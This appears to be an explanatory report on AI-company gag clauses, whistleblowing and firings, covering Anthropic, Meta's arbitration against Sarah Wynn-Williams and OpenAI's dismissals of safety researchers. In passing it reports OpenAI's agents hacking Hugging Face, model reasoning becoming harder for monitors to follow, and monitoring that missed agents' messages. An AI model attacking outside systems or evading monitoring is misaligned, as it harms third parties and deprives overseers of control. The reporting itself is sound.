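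Secrecy also did more harm at Anthropic than it would at most start-ups. Some people outside the company had assumed that if it ever behaved recklessly, its many safety-minded researchers would resign and say why. But if former employees may have secretly promised not to criticize the company, outsiders can't treat their silence as a sign that all is well. Others in the discussion asked why Anthropic had not disclosed its own clauses when the OpenAI story broke, rather than after Habryka drew attention to them.

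The number of people who signed is not public. Companies mostly offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and one employee who left Anthropic in mid-2023 said it had not offered him an agreement. The clauses may therefore have bound only a minority of departing employees.

### What Coxon alleged

Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he spent most of that time at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities.

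Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff had absorbed it but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to do it responsibly. He also alleged that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private.

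Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of a specific failure. He said in an interview with Mills (2026), published as *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. The Straits Times reported that he considered Anthropic's efforts genuine but believed no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

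Almost everything Coxon wrote in his thread was opinion or a report of what colleagues believed. An NDA would ordinarily allow the opinions, but a non-disparagement clause like those Anthropic used until 2024 would have forbidden nearly the whole thread. None of his reported allegations concerned a gagging contract or a threat.

The thread drew far more views than earlier resignations had. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blogger's account of the affair (paddo, 2026), put the first post at 169 million views after five days. Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI had drawn about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million.

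### The equity he gave up

Coxon told Mills that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any equity vests, and he left two months short of that. His first equity would have vested in early November, shortly before the shares began trading.

The size of Coxon's grant is not public. The hypothetical engineer in the earlier example receives $278,500 of equity a year, or about $1.1 million over four years, so the first six months would have brought about $139,000 at the grant price. Coxon's grant may well have been larger, given what AI companies pay for pretraining skills. If he had waited until November, he would have secured only the first six months' equity and lost the rest when he left.

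This sacrifice mattered to his audience because many people suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that such warnings can also serve as advertising. If so, an employee with shares could profit from frightening people. Coxon wrote in his thread that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills contrasted him with researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their stock already vested.

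Giving up money is good evidence that a person means what they say, but attention can be a reward too, and a sincere person can still misjudge the risk. Coxon's sacrifice was easier than it would have been for many colleagues because his four-month-old grant had had little time to grow. Someone who had joined years earlier might have had unvested equity worth many times its original price.

He also still held equity in OpenAI, which could make his motives look suspect, since he was damaging its main rival just before a stock market listing. But in the same thread he criticised OpenAI and suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would presumably have reduced the value of his holding. His equity therefore gave him a reason to keep quiet, if it influenced him at all.

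Coxon's OpenAI equity makes his thread a small test of OpenAI's promises as well. Under the exit agreement OpenAI used until May 2024, a former employee who publicly called the company irresponsible could have lost vested equity. Coxon called it irresponsible and told a reporter the next day that he still had his equity. One day is too short to prove much, but the risk of losing it evidently did not deter him.

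### How Anthropic and its staff responded

Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). It later told CBS in a statement that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. Then, on 13 September, chief executive Dario Amodei said in a CNN interview that he shared far more of Coxon's views than he rejected, as paddo recounts. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei called the pace of AI development a warning sign, said "We need to slow down", and accused the industry of lying about the risks for too long.

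Amodei still disagreed with Coxon about what to do. In an essay published the day before the CNN interview, he wrote that pacing AI development "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In February Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, arguing that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would come to dominate. In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is a fair criticism of the policy, but Amodei's response to Coxon was mild, and none of the company's reported statements attacked Coxon's motives or competence.

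Several people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He considered the risk from current models low.

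Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He stressed that he was not speaking for the company. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts from two more staff members. Anna Wang, who previously worked at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Drake Thomas wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he would still do so once the listing had made it worth a fortune. Nobody could offer Thomas that trade, so his post is evidence of how he felt about the danger, but it doesn't show how he would behave if speaking cost him money.

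The list of supporters was a little shorter than some accounts suggested. paddo counted Joe Benton among the current Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon, but Benton had left two weeks earlier. paddo also listed OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Pachocki had spoken out on the Sunday before the thread. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman also warned that week that AI was entering a frightening phase.

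No report describes Anthropic punishing any of the four employees who posted. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because outsiders would not see a missed promotion or a private warning from a manager. The posts were also close to what Amodei, the chief executive, said within days. In July, he and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. A company can easily tolerate staff who agree with its leader, but it might react differently to an employee who wrote that managers had released a particular model even though it had failed a particular test.

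However, Anthropic had a commercial reason to object to Hubinger's warning. He posted it about ten weeks before the company's shares began trading, and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that it had reverberated on Wall Street and could complicate the listing. If Anthropic tolerated the post anyway, that is stronger evidence of its openness to internal criticism than if the post had posed no commercial risk.

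### What critics disputed

Many objections concerned how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) puts it at about six weeks, or a few months at most. In a post quoted in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer expressed surprise that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon himself said he had worked there for four months, which fits his statement that he was two months short of the six-month vesting date.

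The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the extinction scenario is fantasy, but he defended Coxon against the stories about his tenure. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) called those stories lies, possibly based on a faulty AI-generated profile, and noted that Coxon had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus wrote that Coxon was in a position to know things such as how people at the two companies think, but not things such as whether humanity will survive. That seems the right way to read the thread. Four months is enough to learn what one's colleagues fear, particularly when senior colleagues then confirm it, but being a pretraining researcher gives Coxon no special ability to forecast extinction. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate too.

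Others suspected a publicity campaign. The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo concluded that Coxon had briefed the press in advance, as people with a message usually do. Coxon could have planned the publicity and still been sincere, and such planning cannot explain why Anthropic staff agreed with him.

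Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon never told people what to do about the danger. Coxon did suggest a possible ban to governments, but he offered ordinary readers very little.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball makes the deeper objection that the AI industry itself created the story of extinction and that Coxon, however sincere, was spreading it. Giving up equity does not answer this objection, because people can sincerely believe a story that suits their employer. But the fear extends beyond a few companies. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent saw a 5% chance of AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe.

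### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

A month after Coxon's thread, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged others to leave frontier AI companies too. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, he wrote that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved, and had assumed that others would find solutions in time.

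Bengio's description resembles the financial pressure that is hardest to observe, in which a person with a stake in a company sincerely comes to find its arguments convincing, but he was describing attachment to his research, not to shares. If he is right about himself, paying staff entirely in cash would remove only part of the problem. Bengio also has an interest, since he leads LawZero, a non-profit that does safety research and could gain from an exodus.

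The case for staying is that when a safety researcher like Hubinger resigns, the company loses some of its ability to control its models but may keep building them at the same speed, whereas losing a pretraining researcher like Coxon reduces its ability to build stronger ones. The remaining staff would also be less worried, on average. Anthropic makes a similar argument against pausing alone. Whether the argument holds for an individual employee depends on whether safety staff can change what their employer does. If they mainly reassure customers and investors, Bengio has the better argument.

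Staff who stay can also confirm what others say from outside. The replies from Hubinger and Marks did more for Coxon's credibility than his four months at the company could, and they could not have spoken with the same authority two years after leaving. But staying also lets employees keep their salary and unvested equity, so an employee who concludes that it is right to stay has good reason to distrust that conclusion, even if it is correct.

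In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, and announced that he was joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of the companies' systems. He stressed that his concern was not about one company. He thought luck partly explained why Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's that summer, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An outside evaluator can use a former insider's knowledge without paying them in the developer's shares. But METR can only examine what companies show it, so it still needs some people to stay at those companies.

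### What the listing means for staff who speak

On the night of Coxon's resignation, the investor Azeem Azhar posted that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk of extinction should appear in its listing documents. The prospectus acknowledged existential risks, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. This helps staff modestly, because an employee who repeats in general terms a danger the company has described to investors reveals no secret, and managers would struggle to call the remark disloyal. The acknowledgement would not permit anyone to publish confidential test results.

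The listing matters more because it reduced the company's control over how staff turn their shares into cash. They no longer need the company to arrange a sale, and the lock-up applies equally to critics and supporters.

For the first year, though, most of their wealth depends on the share price. The 315 million shares that insiders could sell on the first day equal only about a ninth of the 2.9 billion options and other units that staff held. An employee who publishes a damaging account in early 2027 could therefore push down the price of shares that they and their colleagues are not yet allowed to sell. Insider trading law also generally bars someone who knows of a serious, undisclosed safety failure at the company from selling until the news is public.

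The listing did not change how unvested equity is treated. A safety researcher who took Bengio's advice next year would still forfeit theirs, whether they left quietly or posted publicly about leaving.

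## Meta's enforcement of a severance agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams

OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2024 that they would stop enforcing many of their non-disparagement agreements with former staff. Meta, however, is enforcing a severance agreement against at least one former employee, Sarah Wynn-Williams, once a policy director at Facebook. Since March 2025, a private arbitrator's order has barred her from criticising the company or promoting her memoir about it. Meta is also seeking $50,000 for each breach of the agreement.

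Few of Wynn-Williams's allegations concern AI, but her case is useful to anyone deciding whether to sign a non-disparagement clause. Meta has used nearly every power such a clause can give a company. Much of the detail comes from her *Complaint* (2026), which she filed against Meta in a California federal court in June 2026, so it is one side's account.

### The agreement she signed in 2017

Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, joined Facebook in 2011 and became its director of global public policy. She alleges that her manager sexually harassed her, and that Facebook dismissed her on 24 August 2017 while she was gathering evidence for its investigators. The company had cleared the manager four weeks earlier. A Meta spokesman later wrote that the company had fired her "for poor performance and toxic behavior" and that its investigation had found her allegations misleading and unfounded.

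Wynn-Williams lost 13,167 unvested stock units when she was dismissed. Her complaint values them at about $8 million based on the 2026 share price, but they were worth far less in 2017. She signed the severance agreement two weeks after her dismissal. Meta says she received $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. That is about eleven times the severance in the earlier example of an AI engineer.

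In return, she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about the company, its staff, its products or her own departure. The word "critical" makes this clause clearer and harsher than OpenAI's. The engineer who wanted to say "this company releases its models too fast" would plainly have broken it by saying so. The clause allowed good-faith opinions given in the course of a later job, but only if they were not disparaging.

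Wynn-Williams argues that she signed under duress. She says she had to sign to keep her health insurance, which she needed after nearly dying in childbirth the year before, and to be reimbursed for about $329,000 she had spent on company business, including luxury hotel rooms for Mark Zuckerberg. She says Facebook then repaid only about $18,000. If her account is accurate, Facebook was partly bargaining with money it already owed her, much as OpenAI did with vested equity.

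Meta says Wynn-Williams entered the agreement voluntarily, according to press reports quoted on Slashdot. The size of the payment supports Meta's claim because it suggests a real bargain, but a large payment doesn't rule out duress if the person had no realistic way to refuse it.

### How Meta obtained the order

Her memoir, *Careless People*, alleges that Facebook worked with the Chinese government on censorship tools and aimed advertising at teenagers when they felt worthless. The publisher, Macmillan, announced the book on 5 March 2025, six days before it went on sale in the US. Meta filed for arbitration on 7 March.

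The parties to a contract can agree to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker, often a lawyer or retired judge, settles their disputes instead of a court. The 2017 agreement sent disputes to the American Arbitration Association, which supplies arbitrators and procedural rules. One side files a demand, and the arbitrator hears both sides in private and issues a binding decision, called an award. The loser can ask a court to cancel the award only on narrow grounds, such as that the arbitrator exceeded their powers, and a judge will not normally reconsider whether the arbitrator was right.

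A full arbitration can take many months, so a party can ask for an emergency arbitrator, who can issue a temporary order within days. Meta had obtained such an order by 12 March. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the emergency arbitrator found Meta would probably win its claim and would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without the order.

Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing. She alleges that Meta sent notice to a defunct email address, then sent the order to a working one on the day Meta won. The same arbitrator considered her objections later that month and kept the order in place, so her absence cannot fully explain the result.

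The order forbids her to criticise Meta or promote the book, and requires her to retract earlier criticism where she can. The free-expression group PEN America criticised the order for applying whether or not she believes her statements are true. The arbitrator did not need to decide whether anything in the book was accurate, because truth is no defence to a claim for breach of a non-disparagement clause. According to her complaint, he made no findings on the book's contents. Meta's spokesman wrote that the ruling "affirms" that her "false and defamatory book should never have been published", but the ruling did not find the book false or defamatory. By June 2026, Meta had not filed a defamation suit, where it could have tried to prove those claims.

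### Why the order did not stop the book

An arbitrator generally has power only over people who agreed to the contract. Meta had named Macmillan and its imprint Flatiron Books in its claim and asked the arbitrator to block publication, but he concluded he had no jurisdiction over either company because neither had signed the severance agreement. Macmillan said the order had "no impact" on it and that it would keep promoting the book, Fortune (2025) reported. Meta would have needed a court order to stop Macmillan, and US courts almost never block a publication in advance.

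*Careless People* became a number one *New York Times* bestseller, so Meta failed to keep the allegations from the public, and its efforts may well have helped sales. But Meta did stop Wynn-Williams from answering questions about the allegations or replying when the company called them false.

The order may also have restricted private conversations. When the emergency arbitrator refused to lift it on 31 March, he suggested that Wynn-Williams could not hold informal discussions with legislators in the US or Europe, because the legislators might repeat the book's claims in public. A similar restriction on an AI researcher could do more harm than a ban on interviews, because legislators without technical training may need several private conversations with an insider before they know what to ask at a public hearing.

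Nine days later, on 9 April, she testified before a US Senate subcommittee at a hearing mainly about Meta's dealings with China. Wynn-Williams told senators that the company had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other new technologies starting in 2015. She linked those briefings to reports that China was developing military AI with Llama, Meta's openly released model. Meta called her testimony false and said that it did not operate its services in China. It declined to say whether it would seek sanctions over her Senate testimony. The sanctions requests described in her complaint concern other public appearances.

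### The price of each breach

In September 2025 the British MP Louise Haigh told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine every time she breached the order. The complaint describes two separate demands. In the main arbitration, Meta is claiming $50,000 in liquidated damages, a fixed sum that does not depend on the harm caused, for each breach of the severance agreement. It also wants further damages and any proceeds from book sales that resulted from the breaches. In March 2026, Meta asked the arbitrator to impose a penalty of $1,500 for each breach of the order itself, along with its legal fees and her income from the events in question.

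*Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta*, a page from Wynn-Williams's UK publisher, Pan Macmillan, includes a statement that the $50,000 threat extends to "every book sale". Her complaint makes a narrower claim, that Meta wants the proceeds of certain sales, which would be far less than $50,000 a copy.

Even without that reading, the claim could ruin her financially. At $50,000 each, sixteen breaches would cost her $800,000, more than the payment she received in 2017, and an author could easily give sixteen interviews in the first two weeks of a book tour. Someone who accepts severance on these terms and then speaks out could end up with less money than if they had turned it down, because they may owe more each time they speak.

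Meta said in September 2025 that Wynn-Williams had not so far been forced to make any payments under the agreement, but she had already changed her behaviour. She says she has declined hundreds of invitations to speak about her book and lost income from cancelled events. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an essay in which she wrote, "So many times I go to say something and just... stop," and described rehearsing sentences in case a word led to another legal letter.

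She also has reason to be unsure what the order allows. In March 2026 Meta complained about events where she had discussed AI and digital warfare, and submitted photographs one of its lawyers had taken at one event. She says she mentioned neither Meta nor the book at any of them. In April the arbitrator now handling the case said she would probably breach the order by appearing anywhere she should know the book would be on sale, or where her presence was likely to encourage sales.

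Wynn-Williams sat silently on stage throughout a panel discussion at the Hay literary festival in May. According to her complaint, Meta still asked for more sanctions, arguing that the other panellists were critics of the company and that the controversy had sold more books. Meta's argument has some commercial logic, since a silent author on stage is good publicity. But if the arbitrator accepts it, a clause about what she may say will also restrict where she can appear.

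### What arbitration kept out of public view

Unlike a lawsuit, arbitration usually doesn't put documents on the public record. Meta published the order on its website the day it won. The rest of the dispute, including the photographs and the arbitrator's remarks in April 2026, stayed largely out of public view until Wynn-Williams put her name to a federal lawsuit fifteen months after the order. Someone without the money or lawyers to sue could have gone through the same process without outsiders hearing about it, so nobody outside the companies can say how many former AI staff have faced similar claims.

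The privacy of arbitration also makes it harder for the next employee to judge the risk. People who signed a similar clause can use a court's published ruling to judge whether theirs is enforceable, but they cannot consult an unpublished award, which would not bind the next arbitrator in any case.

Meta also promised in the agreement not to make disparaging public statements about Wynn-Williams. Its spokesman's post about her "toxic behavior" seems inconsistent with that promise, though Meta could argue that she broke the agreement first by writing the book. So far only Meta has obtained an order. When OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement clauses in 2024, it excluded mutual ones, and this dispute suggests that mutual clauses can be much less balanced in practice than on paper. A former employee may struggle to pay for even the first month of a legal dispute that a company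 can afford to continue for years.

### Where the dispute stands

Wynn-Williams has asked the federal court to cancel the order, halt the arbitration and declare the severance agreement unenforceable. She argues, among other things, that the order violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The amendment restrains the government, so Meta can reply that it does not apply to a private arbitrator enforcing a private contract.

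She also relies on a US law that lets people who allege sexual harassment refuse arbitration they agreed to before the dispute arose. This argument looks more promising, partly because a judge, rather than the arbitrator, decides whether the law applies. Most AI safety critics could not make this argument, however, unless Congress passes one of the bills that would bar forced arbitration in their cases too.

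Her third argument is that Meta had publicly given up clauses like hers. In 2022 its board told shareholders that it did not require staff to sign employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses "that would prevent them from discussing workplace conduct". Wynn-Williams says she relied on this when she decided to publish. The statement makes Meta look inconsistent, but it referred to employment agreements, and she had signed a severance agreement five years earlier. It would also be of little help to an AI researcher who wanted to discuss a model's failed safety test, since that is probably not "workplace conduct".

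At a court hearing in August 2026, Meta argued that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted the $780,000. The arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. Public reports show no final decision from the judge or the arbitrator by early December, and Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*, published on 2 December, described her as still under the order. Meta says the book contains false claims and calls her lawsuit a ploy to sell more copies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

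Meta's best point is that Wynn-Williams took a large sum in return for a promise that she then broke by publishing her book. The promise also did not stop her from going to the authorities. She sent the SEC a 78-page report in 2024, and the penalties Meta has sought, as she describes them, concern the book and her public appearances. Her best point is that Meta has silenced her for more than twenty months without proving that anything in the book is false. If her allegations about teenagers are true, the people with the most reason to hear them were not parties to the agreement.

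### How far the case applies to AI

Wynn-Williams's case is poor evidence of how Meta treats safety concerns among its AI staff. She was a policy executive in a dispute over harassment, not a researcher who had found a dangerous flaw in a model. She left Facebook in 2017, long before Meta released Llama, and her book is mostly about a social network. Meta also dismisses much of the book as old claims. The case doesn't show whether Meta's AI staff sign similar clauses today.

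The case is better evidence of Meta's willingness to enforce a clause after someone has signed it. Meta enforced this one seven and a half years after Wynn-Williams signed it, against a book that was about to receive worldwide attention anyway. A researcher leaving Meta's AI division with a similar agreement would be unwise to assume that the company will forget about it, or that fear of bad publicity will stop the company from enforcing it.

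Wynn-Williams herself drew the connection to AI in a lecture in London on 26 November 2026, where she argued that parliaments, the press and the courts all depend on insiders to warn them about the technology, because "The people who know are on the inside." She could say this only in general terms. *Emily Maitlis's diary* (Maitlis, 2026) reports that Wynn-Williams told the audience of nearly a thousand that she found even speaking there terrifying.

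## Dismissals of safety staff at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

Meta could restrict Wynn-Williams only because she had signed an agreement. An AI company can pressure its current staff without one because it can dismiss them, and dismissed staff can no longer see what the company is building.

Since 2024 OpenAI has dismissed at least six people who worked on safety research or product rules, in three disputed episodes. Each time it gave a reason unrelated to speaking up: a leak in 2024, sex discrimination in January 2026, and mishandling sensitive information that autumn. Five of the six have publicly disputed OpenAI's reason.

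### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, co-led by Jan Leike, which was looking for ways to control AI far more capable than people. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on the safety team. The firings followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon UK.

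On the Dwarkesh Podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. By his account, he sent the memo to board members after a security incident, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. When OpenAI fired him months later, he said, it told him the memo was a major reason.

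By his account, the alleged leak was a document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, and that people at the company often shared ideas with outsiders in this way. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that raising them "did not lead to his separation".

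Aschenbrenner admits sending a document outside the company. The dispute is about whether it was secret, and whether OpenAI would have fired him for it if he had never written the memo. Another possible explanation is office politics, since The Information described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had been involved in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The best evidence for Aschenbrenner's version would be the formal warning, which should have left a dated record, but no lawsuit has made that record public.

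He also said that he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, with close to $1 million of equity at stake. Like Kokotajlo, he probably still had time to sign when OpenAI reversed its policy on 23 May 2024, so he should have kept any equity that had vested. It is not public whether he did, or what happened to Izmailov's equity.

### Ryan Beiermeister and adult mode

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed "adult mode", a planned setting that would let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that she had told colleagues it could harm some users. She also doubted that OpenAI could reliably keep teenagers out or block child exploitation material well enough. OpenAI had fired her in January, within weeks of her objections, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

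OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she called false. It also said her departure was unrelated to anything she had raised.

This reason is even harder for outsiders to check than Aschenbrenner's alleged leak. An employer has to take any discrimination complaint seriously and has good reason to keep the complainant's name and evidence private. But the same privacy would protect a company that used a weak complaint as a pretext to dismiss an awkward executive.

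The most useful missing fact is when the male employee complained. If he did so before Beiermeister objected to adult mode, retaliation is much less likely. If he complained afterwards, or if managers had ignored his complaint until then, her account is more plausible. Sayidali and colleagues argue that retaliation is nearly impossible to prove in such a case, and that this in itself sends a message to everyone still at OpenAI. What happened to Beiermeister's equity is not public.

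### Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni

The biggest dispute arose from the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. OpenAI let two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the hack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

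On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no examples.

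None of the three has pointed to a single document like Aschenbrenner's memo as the cause of their firing. Their concerns were part of their jobs. All three had also posted публicly about AI safety on a regular basis in the weeks before they were fired, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. They thought it was getting worse in the newest models, and Balesni was trying to get rival companies to commit to preserving it. Wang had coined the word "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up.

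Korbak described being called to a meeting where OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The reason he was given was the way he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as replying, "Talking to METR was my job." He said OpenAI gave this reason only verbally and never told him which messages it objected to.

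Balesni's account is similar. He wrote that OpenAI told him on his exit call that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Wang said OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared alongside her own in her inbox, and she clicked on a sensitive one by accident. She said she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

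If that is the whole story, firing Wang was a harsh response to an accident that she reported herself. But OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once. Her account should be the easiest of the three to check, because email systems usually log who opened which message and when. If the logs showed that she opened a series of sensitive messages over several weeks, her account would be much less credible.

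### The letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies

On 8 October the three researchers published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, because these bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The Safety and Security Committee, which is a committee of the board, has the most power of the three. Under OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, it can stop the release of a model. But its members do not build the models, so they depend on staff to tell them when something is wrong.

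Korbak and colleagues first denied being the source of a 1 September article in The Information. The article described a supposed new technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The researchers wrote that they did not know who the source was and had no motive to leak, because the article had undermined their own work on getting companies to limit such techniques.

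The argument about motive is fairly weak, since a researcher worried about unmonitorable models might well want the public to hear about one. The denial is stronger evidence, because it is specific and OpenAI could contradict it if it had records of contact with the reporter. OpenAI has not accused the three of that leak in any of its reported statements. The three were answering rumours inside the company, which also included an allegation about a shared board-level memo. They said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised the memo with them.

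The largest part of their defence concerned working norms. They wrote that OpenAI had always encouraged safety staff to draw on independent experts, and that close contact with METR had been essential for building trust. By their account, the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, so OpenAI was still writing its rules during the work, and Korbak made "every effort" to follow them as they stood. They said Balesni had discussed his work on monitorability with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

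The researchers wrote that they did not "believe" they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders, which is a more careful claim than a flat denial. Balesni, like Aschenbrenner two years earlier, acknowledges that he gave outsiders material after removing the sensitive parts. If OpenAI thought he had left something sensitive in, both sides could be describing the same documents honestly.

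For example, suppose METR asks how many of the agents' messages OpenAI's monitoring missed, and the figure is in an internal draft that no lawyer has approved for release. An employee in Korbak's position has been told to help METR reach an accurate answer, but the company's general policy on sensitive information may forbid giving the figure. If the employee gives it, a manager could later call that good cooperation or a serious breach, unless a written rule sets out who can approve the disclosure. The researchers asked OpenAI for such rules, so that nobody would have "to guess where the shifting lines now are".

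Third, they claimed that colleagues were now afraid to speak, and afraid to work with outsiders in ways that had been normal a month earlier. Wang wrote in her own post that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

The three had already left OpenAI, so they could know about this fear only from former colleagues. No survey of OpenAI's staff supports or contradicts their claim. It is still plausible, even if OpenAI fired them for good reasons. Staff who do not know exactly what the three were fired for may avoid anything similar, which for a safety researcher could include returning a call from METR.

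### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI replied on X the next day, 9 October, that it had parted ways with the three after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

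The company also gave NPR an internal memo from an unnamed research leader, which it said it had shared with staff on 7 October, the day before the letter became public. The leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations to keep working with outside auditors, keep models monitorable and maintain an open culture. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote. The three bodies addressed in the letter do not appear to have replied publicly.

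OpenAI's statements about METR are hard to reconcile. Forlini reports that the company did not link the firings to communication with METR, the only reason Korbak says he was given. But OpenAI told NPR, in NPR's paraphrase, that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the problem. The company may have been trying to say as little as possible about individual employees.

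Privacy is a reasonable explanation for vague public statements, since publishing an employee's alleged misconduct can be unfair to them and invite a lawsuit. It does not explain why the company would refuse to give the employees the details, because a private letter listing the messages and the policies they broke would have revealed nothing new to the public. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not.

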